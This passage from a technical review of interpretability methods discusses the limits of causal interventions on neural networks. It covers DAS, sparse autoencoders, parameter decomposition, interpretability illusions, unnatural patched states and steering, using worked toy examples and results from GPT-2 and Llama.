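Causal tests can also replace purely correlational comparisons between systems, such as RSA. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) objected that the usual comparisons between brains and image classifiers measure shared variance, whether or not it matters to the task. They replaced the activity of a classifier's layer with activity predicted from brain recordings and checked whether the classifier could still recognise the object. In all three of their datasets, every region along the ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, corresponded best with later layers, whereas the standard account pairs early visual areas with early layers.

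This test is stricter than RSA, because matching a lot of irrelevant variance won't produce the right label. But it intervenes on the classifier, not the brain, so it shows that a brain region carries information about the object's category in a form a classifier can use, without showing whether the rest of the brain uses it. It also tests only what the classifier needs to name the object. If the region computed a weaker feature irrelevant to the label, the classifier could succeed without it.

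### Where the hypotheses come from

DAS can find a feature that accounts for very little of the variance, because it selects directions by their effect on the output, but researchers have to propose the feature first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the term "what-then-where" for this strategy of choosing an algorithm and then searching for it in the network. If researchers get their ideas from tools that favour strong features, they will test those features carefully but never think of the weak ones.

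Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular tool for finding candidate features, have this bias built into their training. An SAE rewrites a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, using only a few of them for each input. If $c_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ and $\tilde h$ is the reconstruction, the standard training loss is

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert h - \tilde h\rVert^2 + \varphi \sum_j |c_j|$$

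The first term penalises squared error, which depends on variance, and the second penalises using many directions. In the invented layer with two nouns, leaving out the subject's number adds 9 to the squared error and leaving out the other noun's number adds 1, even though their roles are equal. If the second term makes an SAE drop one of them, it will keep the subject's number.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the SAE is trained to preserve. They feed the reconstruction through the rest of the frozen network and compare the resulting predictions $\tilde y$ with the original ones $y$:

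$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\tilde y, y) + \varphi \sum_j |c_j|$$

Training an end-to-end sparse autoencoder (SAE) penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Capturing a direction with a lot of variance but no effect on the predictions does not reduce this penalty. In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, a standard SAE needed about 69 active directions per word to keep the increase in the model's prediction error to 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed about 28 for nearly the same result. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve it.

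The end-to-end SAE can get the right predictions in the wrong way. Its reconstructions led to activity in later layers that was much further from the original than a standard SAE's, and training it again from a different random start gave quite different directions. Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that many sets of directions can produce the same output through different paths. When they added a penalty for squared error in all the later layers, the later activity moved closer to the original and the directions became reproducible, but the SAE needed about 37 active directions instead of 28. Squared error in later layers also gives more weight to strong features there, and they acknowledge that the extra penalty may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. The reply to the objection therefore works only in part, because variance matters more again as the SAE is made to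 follow the network's own path more closely.

Parameter decomposition looks for candidates in the network's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes all the weights as a sum of components, $\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. The original method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but they still worked with small models.

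The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces and trains a second network to estimate the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of pieces with $g_c = 0$, each wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both doesn't change the output but removing only one does, so the method should count both as important. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on random ones and on ones chosen to change the output the most.

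Variance earns nothing here either, because the weights leading into an idle unit have no importance however much the unit varies.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each word. Many were easy to interpret, and they could edit some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

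However, the decomposition is only approximately faithful. When unimportant pieces were removed at random, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Removals chosen to do damage were much worse, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that removing certain combinations of pieces labelled unimportant can ruin the output.

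### Causes that hide other causes

Mueller (2024) raises a different problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Most interventions rely on the assumption that removing a component that causes an effect will change that effect. This fails when two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, taking away just one rock doesn't save the bottle.

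Suppose two neurons, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are each either 0 or 1, and a later neuron $B$ triggers the behaviour. Mueller distinguishes two cases. In overdetermination, both causes act at once and the effect levels off, as in $B = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. In pre-emption, the first cause also switches off the second, which acts only as a backup, as in $B = a_1 + 0.8\,a_2(1-a_1)$.

| Intervention | $B$ under overdetermination | $B$ under pre-emption |
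|---|---|---|
| None (both neurons on) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $a_1$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Remove $a_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Start with both off, add $a_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Start with both off, add $a_2$ | 1 | 0.8 |

Removing one neuron at a time reveals neither cause under overdetermination. Under pre-emption it reveals $a_1$, but only because the backup is imperfect. If the 0.8 were 1, this method would reveal neither neuron.

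A strong intervention can hide a weaker cause in the same way. Once a researcher has pushed $a_1$ to its full value, $B$ is at its maximum and changing $a_2$ has no effect. The intervention shows that $a_1$ is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network relies on $a_1$ alone, or even mainly, when nobody intervenes.

Mueller still recommends causal tests, but more kinds of them. The last two rows of the table show that turning on each neuron for an input where both are off identifies both causes. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend patching in both directions between a pair of prompts. Researchers can also remove the causes they already know and search again, which should reveal backups. They can search over groups of components too, though trying every group is impossible.

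It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Pre-emption does occur in language models. When researchers remove the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) that normally do a job, some other heads take over. But Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. The danger is greater when researchers discard every component whose effect falls below some threshold, because they may discard many small causes that matter together.

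Parameter decomposition solves only half of this problem. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each sufficient, the method can't label both unimportant, since removing both would change the output. But it can meet all its requirements by labelling just one as important, and the penalty on the number of important pieces favours this.

Mueller also warns that one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. His example comes from Pythia-70m, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced how it continues a numbered list and found a feature for "next in the sequence" with no apparent cause, because they had kept only components with a direct effect on the answer. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, he found earlier features for individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. In both cases the remedy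 is another intervention, so the objection applies more to incomplete searches than to causal testing itself.

### Maps that can align anything

The objection by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, goes deeper, because it concerns false positives. DAS uses a rotation to translate between the network and the algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Any invertible function will do. Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow every such function, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

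- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs give the same activity at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activity that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the problem is that an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces its own activity, so the map can assign any coordinates to each one. Swapping coordinates between two inputs usually gives a combination that belongs to no input, and the map can send this combination to any activity, including one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. In that case, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only reads out the result.

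The experiments show that such maps can be learned. When the task was comparing pairs of objects, rotations no longer aligned the algorithm with the network by the third layer, but nonlinear maps scored close to 100% in all three layers. They also scored over 80% on networks with random, untrained weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained models of every size. These results go further than the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

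One of several replies is that the map should have to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that were not in the training data, IIA was low, as expected if the maps had memorised the names. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed this failure.

Another option is to use only linear maps. The linear map's score on the largest Pythia model rose roughly as the model's ability did and approached 100% only at the end of training, as it should if the map reflects the network. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. Some features seem to have nonlinear representations, which a linear map would miss. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even this map may itself have learned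 some of the task. Geiger and colleagues had already found that rotations can raise IIA on an untrained network if its hidden layer is far larger than the input, but not in small networks. Researchers should at least report the score on an untrained network of the same size.

Philosophers have long argued that if any mapping counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits. One checks whether $a_1 = a_2$ and whether $a_3 = a_4$, then compares the results. The other also checks whether $a_1 = a_2$, but computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, so no part of it stores whether $a_3 = a_4$. A one-to-one recoding still turns the second circuit into the first, because comparing the final answer with whether $a_1 = a_2$ recovers whether $a_3 = a_4$. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose rules for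 mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and suggest judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that interventions can mislead even when they use only linear maps. In its example, a language model is given an extra unit that records the gender of the subject but connects to nothing. Suppose this unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while a second unit, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1), and both take *is*. The two states differ by (6, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal between the two units is (3, 3). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along this diagonal therefore gives (0, 2), and the verb changes to *are*, as if gender controlled it.

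This is easier when the idle feature is strong. If the gender unit were only ever −1 or 1, the same patch would give (0, 0), which favors neither answer. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They report that DAS finds such features in pretrained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Parasite features are related to an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, though Wu and colleagues replied that such cases need not count against an intervention.

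In the invented case, the parasite is easy to detect. Patching the gender unit alone leaves the verb as *is*, and the number unit has the same value in both sentences, so neither unit can explain the change by itself. In a language model, however, nobody knows in advance which two directions to separate. Another warning sign, which doesn't require knowing the directions, is that no ordinary sentence puts these two units in the state (0, 2).

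## The view that an intervention counts only if the altered state is natural

If no ordinary input produces the state that an intervention creates, we may learn little from the network's response about how it processes ordinary inputs. One answer is to require both that the intervention change the output as predicted and that the altered activity lie within the natural distribution. Applied strictly, this would rule out most steering and much patching. Grant and colleagues allow departures from this distribution that don't affect later layers.

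### How a patch can work through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch moves the target activity to the source's position along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$\hat h = h_t + \big[v\cdot(h_s - h_t)\big]\,v$$

Patching along $v$ can change the output only if the source and target differ along $v$ and later layers respond to movement along $v$. When $v$ encodes the feature, both conditions hold for the same reason. But $v$ can also be a mixture of two unrelated directions, one along which the source and target differ and another that later layers respond to.

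Suppose the activity along a direction $n$ tracks the feature, but later layers ignore $n$. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Suppose also that movement along another direction $q$, at right angles to $n$, would change the output, but the activity along $q$ hardly varies on ordinary inputs. They call this direction dormant. Patching along $n$ alone has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching along $q$ alone has no effect because the source and target already agree there. Now patch along $v = (n+q)/\sqrt2$, and write $\Delta = n\cdot(h_s-h_t)$ for the gap between source and target along $n$:

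$$\hat h = h_t + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\,v = h_t + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,n + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,q$$

Later layers are unaffected by the movement along $n$, but they respond to the movement along $q$, which no ordinary input produces. This movement grows with $\Delta$, so the effect is stronger when the idle direction has a lot of variance. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is largest when the two directions are mixed in equal parts.

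The same arithmetic applies to the parasite feature in the previous section, where $\Delta$ was 6 and half of it moved the number unit from −1 to 2. The only difference is that the number unit varies across ordinary sentences, though not between "the man" and "the woman".

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number. An input $x$ produces the hidden activity $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, the possible patches give:

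| Patch | Hidden activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Replacing both of the first two units does not change the output, but patching one direction within them changes it exactly as patching the unit that carries the signal does.

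### The same effect in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, which reads from the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. The MLP computes the values of its hidden units and adds a result back to the stream through an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, but the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The hidden activity therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions of disconnected directions, which have no effect on the rest of the network.

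Makelov and colleagues looked for what they call the illusion in sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 small finds the answer. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

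They used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP's hidden activity and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names and sentence templates absent from the DAS training data. Their main measure was the fall in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the patch removes the model's preference for the correct name.

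| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the main name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

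Intervening on the direction in the MLP moved the model almost halfway to having no preference, although replacing the whole MLP activity made it slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under a comparable test. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-picking heads' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. DAS can therefore find a faithful direction or a misleading one, depending on where researchers apply it. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream, because every signal at that word position must pass through it.

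The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Grant and colleagues give an example with the readout $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, in a network where the first two units are always equal. Patching the second unit from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, which is the source's output, even though the first two units always cancel out on ordinary inputs. Both groups think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in trained networks.

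Makelov and colleagues also sampled random MLP weights of a similar scale to the real ones and used DAS to search for a direction in the random MLP's activity. They patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than that of the direction found in the real MLP. The misleading direction therefore exists because of where the layer sits in the network, and the layer need not have learned anything about names.

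Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could make the model answer "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, ignores, and patching the whole MLP activity did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes one fact by making a small edit to $W_{\text{out}}$, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, but not after removing the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores. This is not a problem for ROME as an editing method, but a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in that layer.

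### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these cases reflect how distributed representations work, and that Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion can also reject a good explanation.

Their example is the copying network, where the third unit is supposed to be the faithful direction. The readout is (0, 2, 1), so it ignores part of that direction:

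$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,0.4,0.2)}_{\text{not ignored}}$$

Patching with only the part of the faithful direction that the readout uses changes the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching with the full direction changes it to 5. The direction loses 80% of its effect, so it looks like an illusion even though it is faithful.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. This vector is shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. But the misleading mixture now passes too, because a single linear output responds to only one direction, and removing the part it ignores leaves that same direction whichever one we start from. Without rescaling,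 the mixture gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit. The objection therefore still holds, because the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues had already granted that the distinction is artificial here. If we rotate the hidden layer, the mixture carries the signal and the third unit becomes a blend of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They argue that real transformers are different because the same rotation would mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and researchers have found that MLPs and attention heads tend to have different functions.

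Requiring a natural state doesn't settle the matter either. Every natural state of the copying network has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so (1, 0, 5), which results from patching the third unit, is just as unnatural as (3, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay within the set of states that inputs can produce. The source and target activity do, but these two patches show that the result may not. Wu and colleagues are right about the broader geometric point that nothing in training stops activity from varying in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often contain an ignored part.

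They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 91.6% right. They read this as a failure to find any structure, because in other work they routinely see much higher scores, such as about 85% for a larger model on a simple reasoning task. They add that the logit difference can fall sharply when nothing important has changed. If a patch lowers the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

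The experiment was unlike that extreme case, though. The average logit difference was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% fall in the difference would reduce those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also argue that a patch to one component shouldn't have to change the answer when several components contribute to it. Wu and colleagues' own replication supports this argument, because DAS scored 0% on each individual attention head in layer 8 but about 48% on the heads' combined output. A score near zero for one component is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

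Wu and colleagues have a better case on the experiment with facts. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. DAS could pass this test with a trivial algorithm that always gives the source's answer, and the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and templates for testing.

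The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues also found that name position emerges mainly in the attention heads of layer 8, and that the MLP carries almost none of it. The MLP direction is therefore hard to defend as a discovery about the network's representations, especially since random weights produce such a direction too. But Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't misleading merely because it relies on a part the network ignores.

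### How often interventions leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues looked at unnatural states more generally, beginning with ordinary patching of individual units. Suppose that a layer has two units and that its natural states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source at $c + (r, 0)$, on the right edge, and a target at $c + (0, r)$, on the top edge. Patching the first unit gives

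$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat h - c\rVert = r\sqrt2,$$

which is 41% further from the centre than any natural state. They prove that the only convex shapes without such pairs are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. More generally, the natural states must include every combination of the values that the individual units take. The four points of the invented layer for subject number meet this condition, which is why patching never took that layer outside its natural distribution.

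The proof guarantees that some pairs will leave the disc, but not that most will. If the natural states were spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs would land outside it. How often this happens in a real network depends on the shape of its activity, so Grant and colleagues measured three common methods:

- Difference vectors, in a replication of an experiment on how a model links entities to their attributes. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 contexts.
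- Sparse autoencoders, with 2,000 reconstructed vectors from a later layer of the same model.
- Boundless DAS, with 1,000 patched vectors from the model and layer of the original study.

They compared natural and altered activity using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. The gap was visible even in plots of just the two directions with the most variance. For difference vectors, it was visible even though they plotted the layer with the smallest distance. The sparse autoencoder produced a gap even though they only replaced the activity with its reconstruction and didn't try to change any feature.

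Grant and colleagues emphasise that these measurements don't show that the three methods give wrong answers. A large distance may lie in directions that don't affect the output, and whether such distances can identify misleading interventions is a separate question.

### Departures that later layers ignore

The simplest harmless departure lies in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, the set of changes $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$. Then

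$$W(h+\delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh,$$

and everything after the multiplication stays the same. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the later layers together. If $\psi$ is the whole computation from a layer onwards, a change belongs to the "behavioral null-space" when adding it to any state in a chosen set leaves the output of $\psi$ the same.

An intervention can produce an unnatural state without undermining a claim about which directions control the output, for example when a later layer uses only the sign of a variable. Suppose two variables usually rise and fall together, so that natural states include (1, 1) and (3, 3), and only the sign of the second variable affects the output. Patching the second variable from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which may never occur naturally. The output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive.

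Whether a departure from the natural state is harmless depends on the claim being tested, as the copying network illustrates. The misleading patch produced (3, 2, 1), while the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The difference, (−2, 2, −4), doesn't change the readout, since $2\times2 - 4 = 0$. The patch is harmless for a claim about what the whole layer computes, but seriously misleading for a claim about which unit carries the signal. The second unit now supplies 4 of the 5 and the third unit only 1, whereas on natural inputs the third unit supplies all of it. Patching the third unit instead produces a state that differs from the natural one only in the first unit, which has no outgoing connection.

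Grant and colleagues warn of this problem with claims about individual weights. A change can also affect the intermediate layers but cancel out by the final output, so it may undermine a claim about one of those layers without undermining a claim about behaviour. Researchers also sometimes want to leave the natural distribution, for instance to check that the network ignores a direction.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check for researchers who only care about the final output. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the altered one and computes the altered state's departure from that surface. The researcher then adds this departure to many natural states and sees whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues caution that the check is approximate, since it can miss effects that appear in contexts outside the test set.

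### A unit that no natural input activates

A harmful departure may activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that has four inputs to a layer of three units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative values into zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
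u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is

$$(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).$$

Adding this vector to the two class B states should turn them into class A.

| State | Activity $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
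|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

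Steering changes the answer to "A" in both cases. In case 1 it does so entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. A researcher who saw only the output would count this as a success, although the network never uses $u_3$ to recognise class A without steering.

In case 2, $u_3$ stays at zero and the answer changes through $u_1$, which also detects a natural class A state, although Grant and colleagues describe the steering as working only through the unnatural pathway. The state is still unnatural. $u_1$ is active only because steering left half of the original value of $h_4$ in place, and in natural inputs only class B has a positive $h_4$. Checking which units are active, one of the safeguards that Grant and colleagues recommend, would catch case 1 but not case 2.

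They also propose a projection test, which moves the altered state to the nearest point between the natural class A states and checks whether the effect survives. It does not, which they take as confirmation that the departure from the natural distribution caused the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both steered states project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The test therefore cannot distinguish the case that uses a silent unit from the one that doesn't. That point is also the mean of class A, which the network does not classify as class A. It happens to be the only point on the line between the two class A states where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both off. At every other point, one of them is active, so the sum is above zero.

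The projection itself could therefore cause the effect to fail. The average of two natural states isn't necessarily natural, and a network with ReLUs may respond to it quite differently than to either one. Several remedies could have the same problem because they pull altered activity towards an average.

### Effects that appear only in another context

An unnatural state can also look harmless in the experiment but change the output later. Grant and colleagues extend the same network with a context value $z$ and a third possible answer, C. The scores are now

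$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + z - 1,$$

and the network gives A when A and B tie. For the steered state in case 1, $u_3 = 0.5$, so A scores 0.25 and C scores $z - 0.5$. The network answers "A" as long as $z$ is below 0.75 and "C" above that.

No natural state produces a C answer unless $z$ exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues state a looser limit of 1.) An experiment with $z = 0.5$ would therefore find that steering worked as intended, while the same steering at $z = 1$ would produce an answer that neither class A nor class B normally produces. Steering in case 2 avoids this problem because $u_3$ stays at zero.

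Nobody can test a language model in every context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report any departure outside the null space and repeat the intervention in varied contexts. Repeating the intervention seems more useful than reporting the departure if the departure is large but its consequences are unknown, and it doesn't require researchers to define the natural distribution.

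### Training a patch to stay close to natural states

One remedy is to make naturalness part of the search for a patch. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work, starts by finding natural inputs that have the feature values the patched state should have. If a patch is supposed to produce a plural subject and a singular second noun, for example, researchers collect ordinary sentences with that combination. They average the activity on those sentences to get a goal, $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the distance from the patched state to it:

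$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}), \qquad L = \epsilon L_{\text{CL}} + L_{\text{DAS}}$$

$\epsilon$ weights naturalness against getting the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. For small values of $\epsilon$, the altered activity moved closer to natural activity while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. The original dataset contained few inputs with the right combination of values, so they had to generate such an input for each patch.

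They also tested a version of the new loss that uses only the directions DAS assigns to the features and omits the behavioural loss. The synthetic test data had ten classes in a two-by-five grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the feature dimensions, and the new loss reduced it to 0.007. IIA was about equal, at 0.997 and 0.999, so behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference between the two solutions.

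The more natural solution also transferred better. When Grant and colleagues learned the alignment on a tight cluster of classes and tested it on a more widely spaced one, or the reverse, the new loss gave higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, the distance in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between those losses and does not prove that the distance itself harms transfer.

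The loss also has the weakness of averages, because its goal is an average. For class A in the ReLU network, the goal would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), a state the network never produces and does not treat as class A. Researchers use the hypothesised algorithm to decide which inputs have matching values, so if the algorithm leaves out a distinction that the network makes, the average will mix states that the network keeps separate.

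### Correcting the activity with a generative model

A different remedy needs no algorithm. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a model on one billion activity vectors from a language model reading web text, so that it learned what natural activity looks like. They used diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, each vector $z_0$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$,

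$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and the diffusion model learns which way to move $z_t$ to get back to a natural vector. To correct a steered state, Luo and colleagues mix it half and half with noise ($t = 0.5$) and let the model remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise gives the model more freedom to correct the state but preserves less of the original steering.

They checked the model by measuring the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated vectors and real ones, where lower is better. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the largest diffusion model scored 0.53, sparse autoencoder reconstructions scored 1.99, and two sets of real vectors compared with each other scored 0.22. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding scores were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the generated vectors still differed clearly from real ones by this measure, though plots of the two main directions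 looked nearly the same.

Adding noise to unsteered activity and then removing it still does some damage. It raised the larger Llama's prediction error by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

Luo and colleagues steered the larger model along 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder and asked a language model to rate how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. At equal fluency, the corrected text expressed the concept better. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about determining a method over and over, while the corrected version gave a readable sentence about official testing methods. They found similar gains when steering a chat model towards three character traits, including "evil". In an experiment on positive sentiment, diffusion models trained with more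 computing power gave larger gains.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) moves the model's activity along a curved surface learned from that activity, instead of pushing it in a straight line. It evaluates a path partly by whether the model's outputs stay plausible along the way.

Plausible output is a reasonable goal for steering, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues treats each word's activity separately, without information about the sentence or the feature under study. It can move a state towards activity that is natural for some word in some text, but not necessarily for this word in this sentence. It may also change other features, and the output would then reflect those changes as well as the intended push.

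Even a natural state can mislead, as zero ablation did in the invented layer for subject number. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that bringing the altered state closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it, since a small departure can activate a silent unit. They also have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful, because that depends on the claim being tested. The patch to the copying network, for example, is good evidence of what output the layer can produce but misleading evidence of which units produce it.

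## What the size of a steering effect measures

Even when a steered state looks natural, the size of its effect is hard to interpret. A small push may change a network's answer because the feature is important, or because the network represents the feature weakly, so that the activity for one value lies close to the activity for the other.

### Flipping a strong and a weak feature

Lampinen and colleagues tested this on one of the MLPs they had trained to compute an easy and a hard feature. For each feature, they added or subtracted multiples of its difference vector for every test input. Pushes along the easy feature's vector could flip all the network's answers about that feature without changing any about the hard one. Pushes along the hard feature's vector did the reverse, although an extremely large push also changed some answers about the easy feature.

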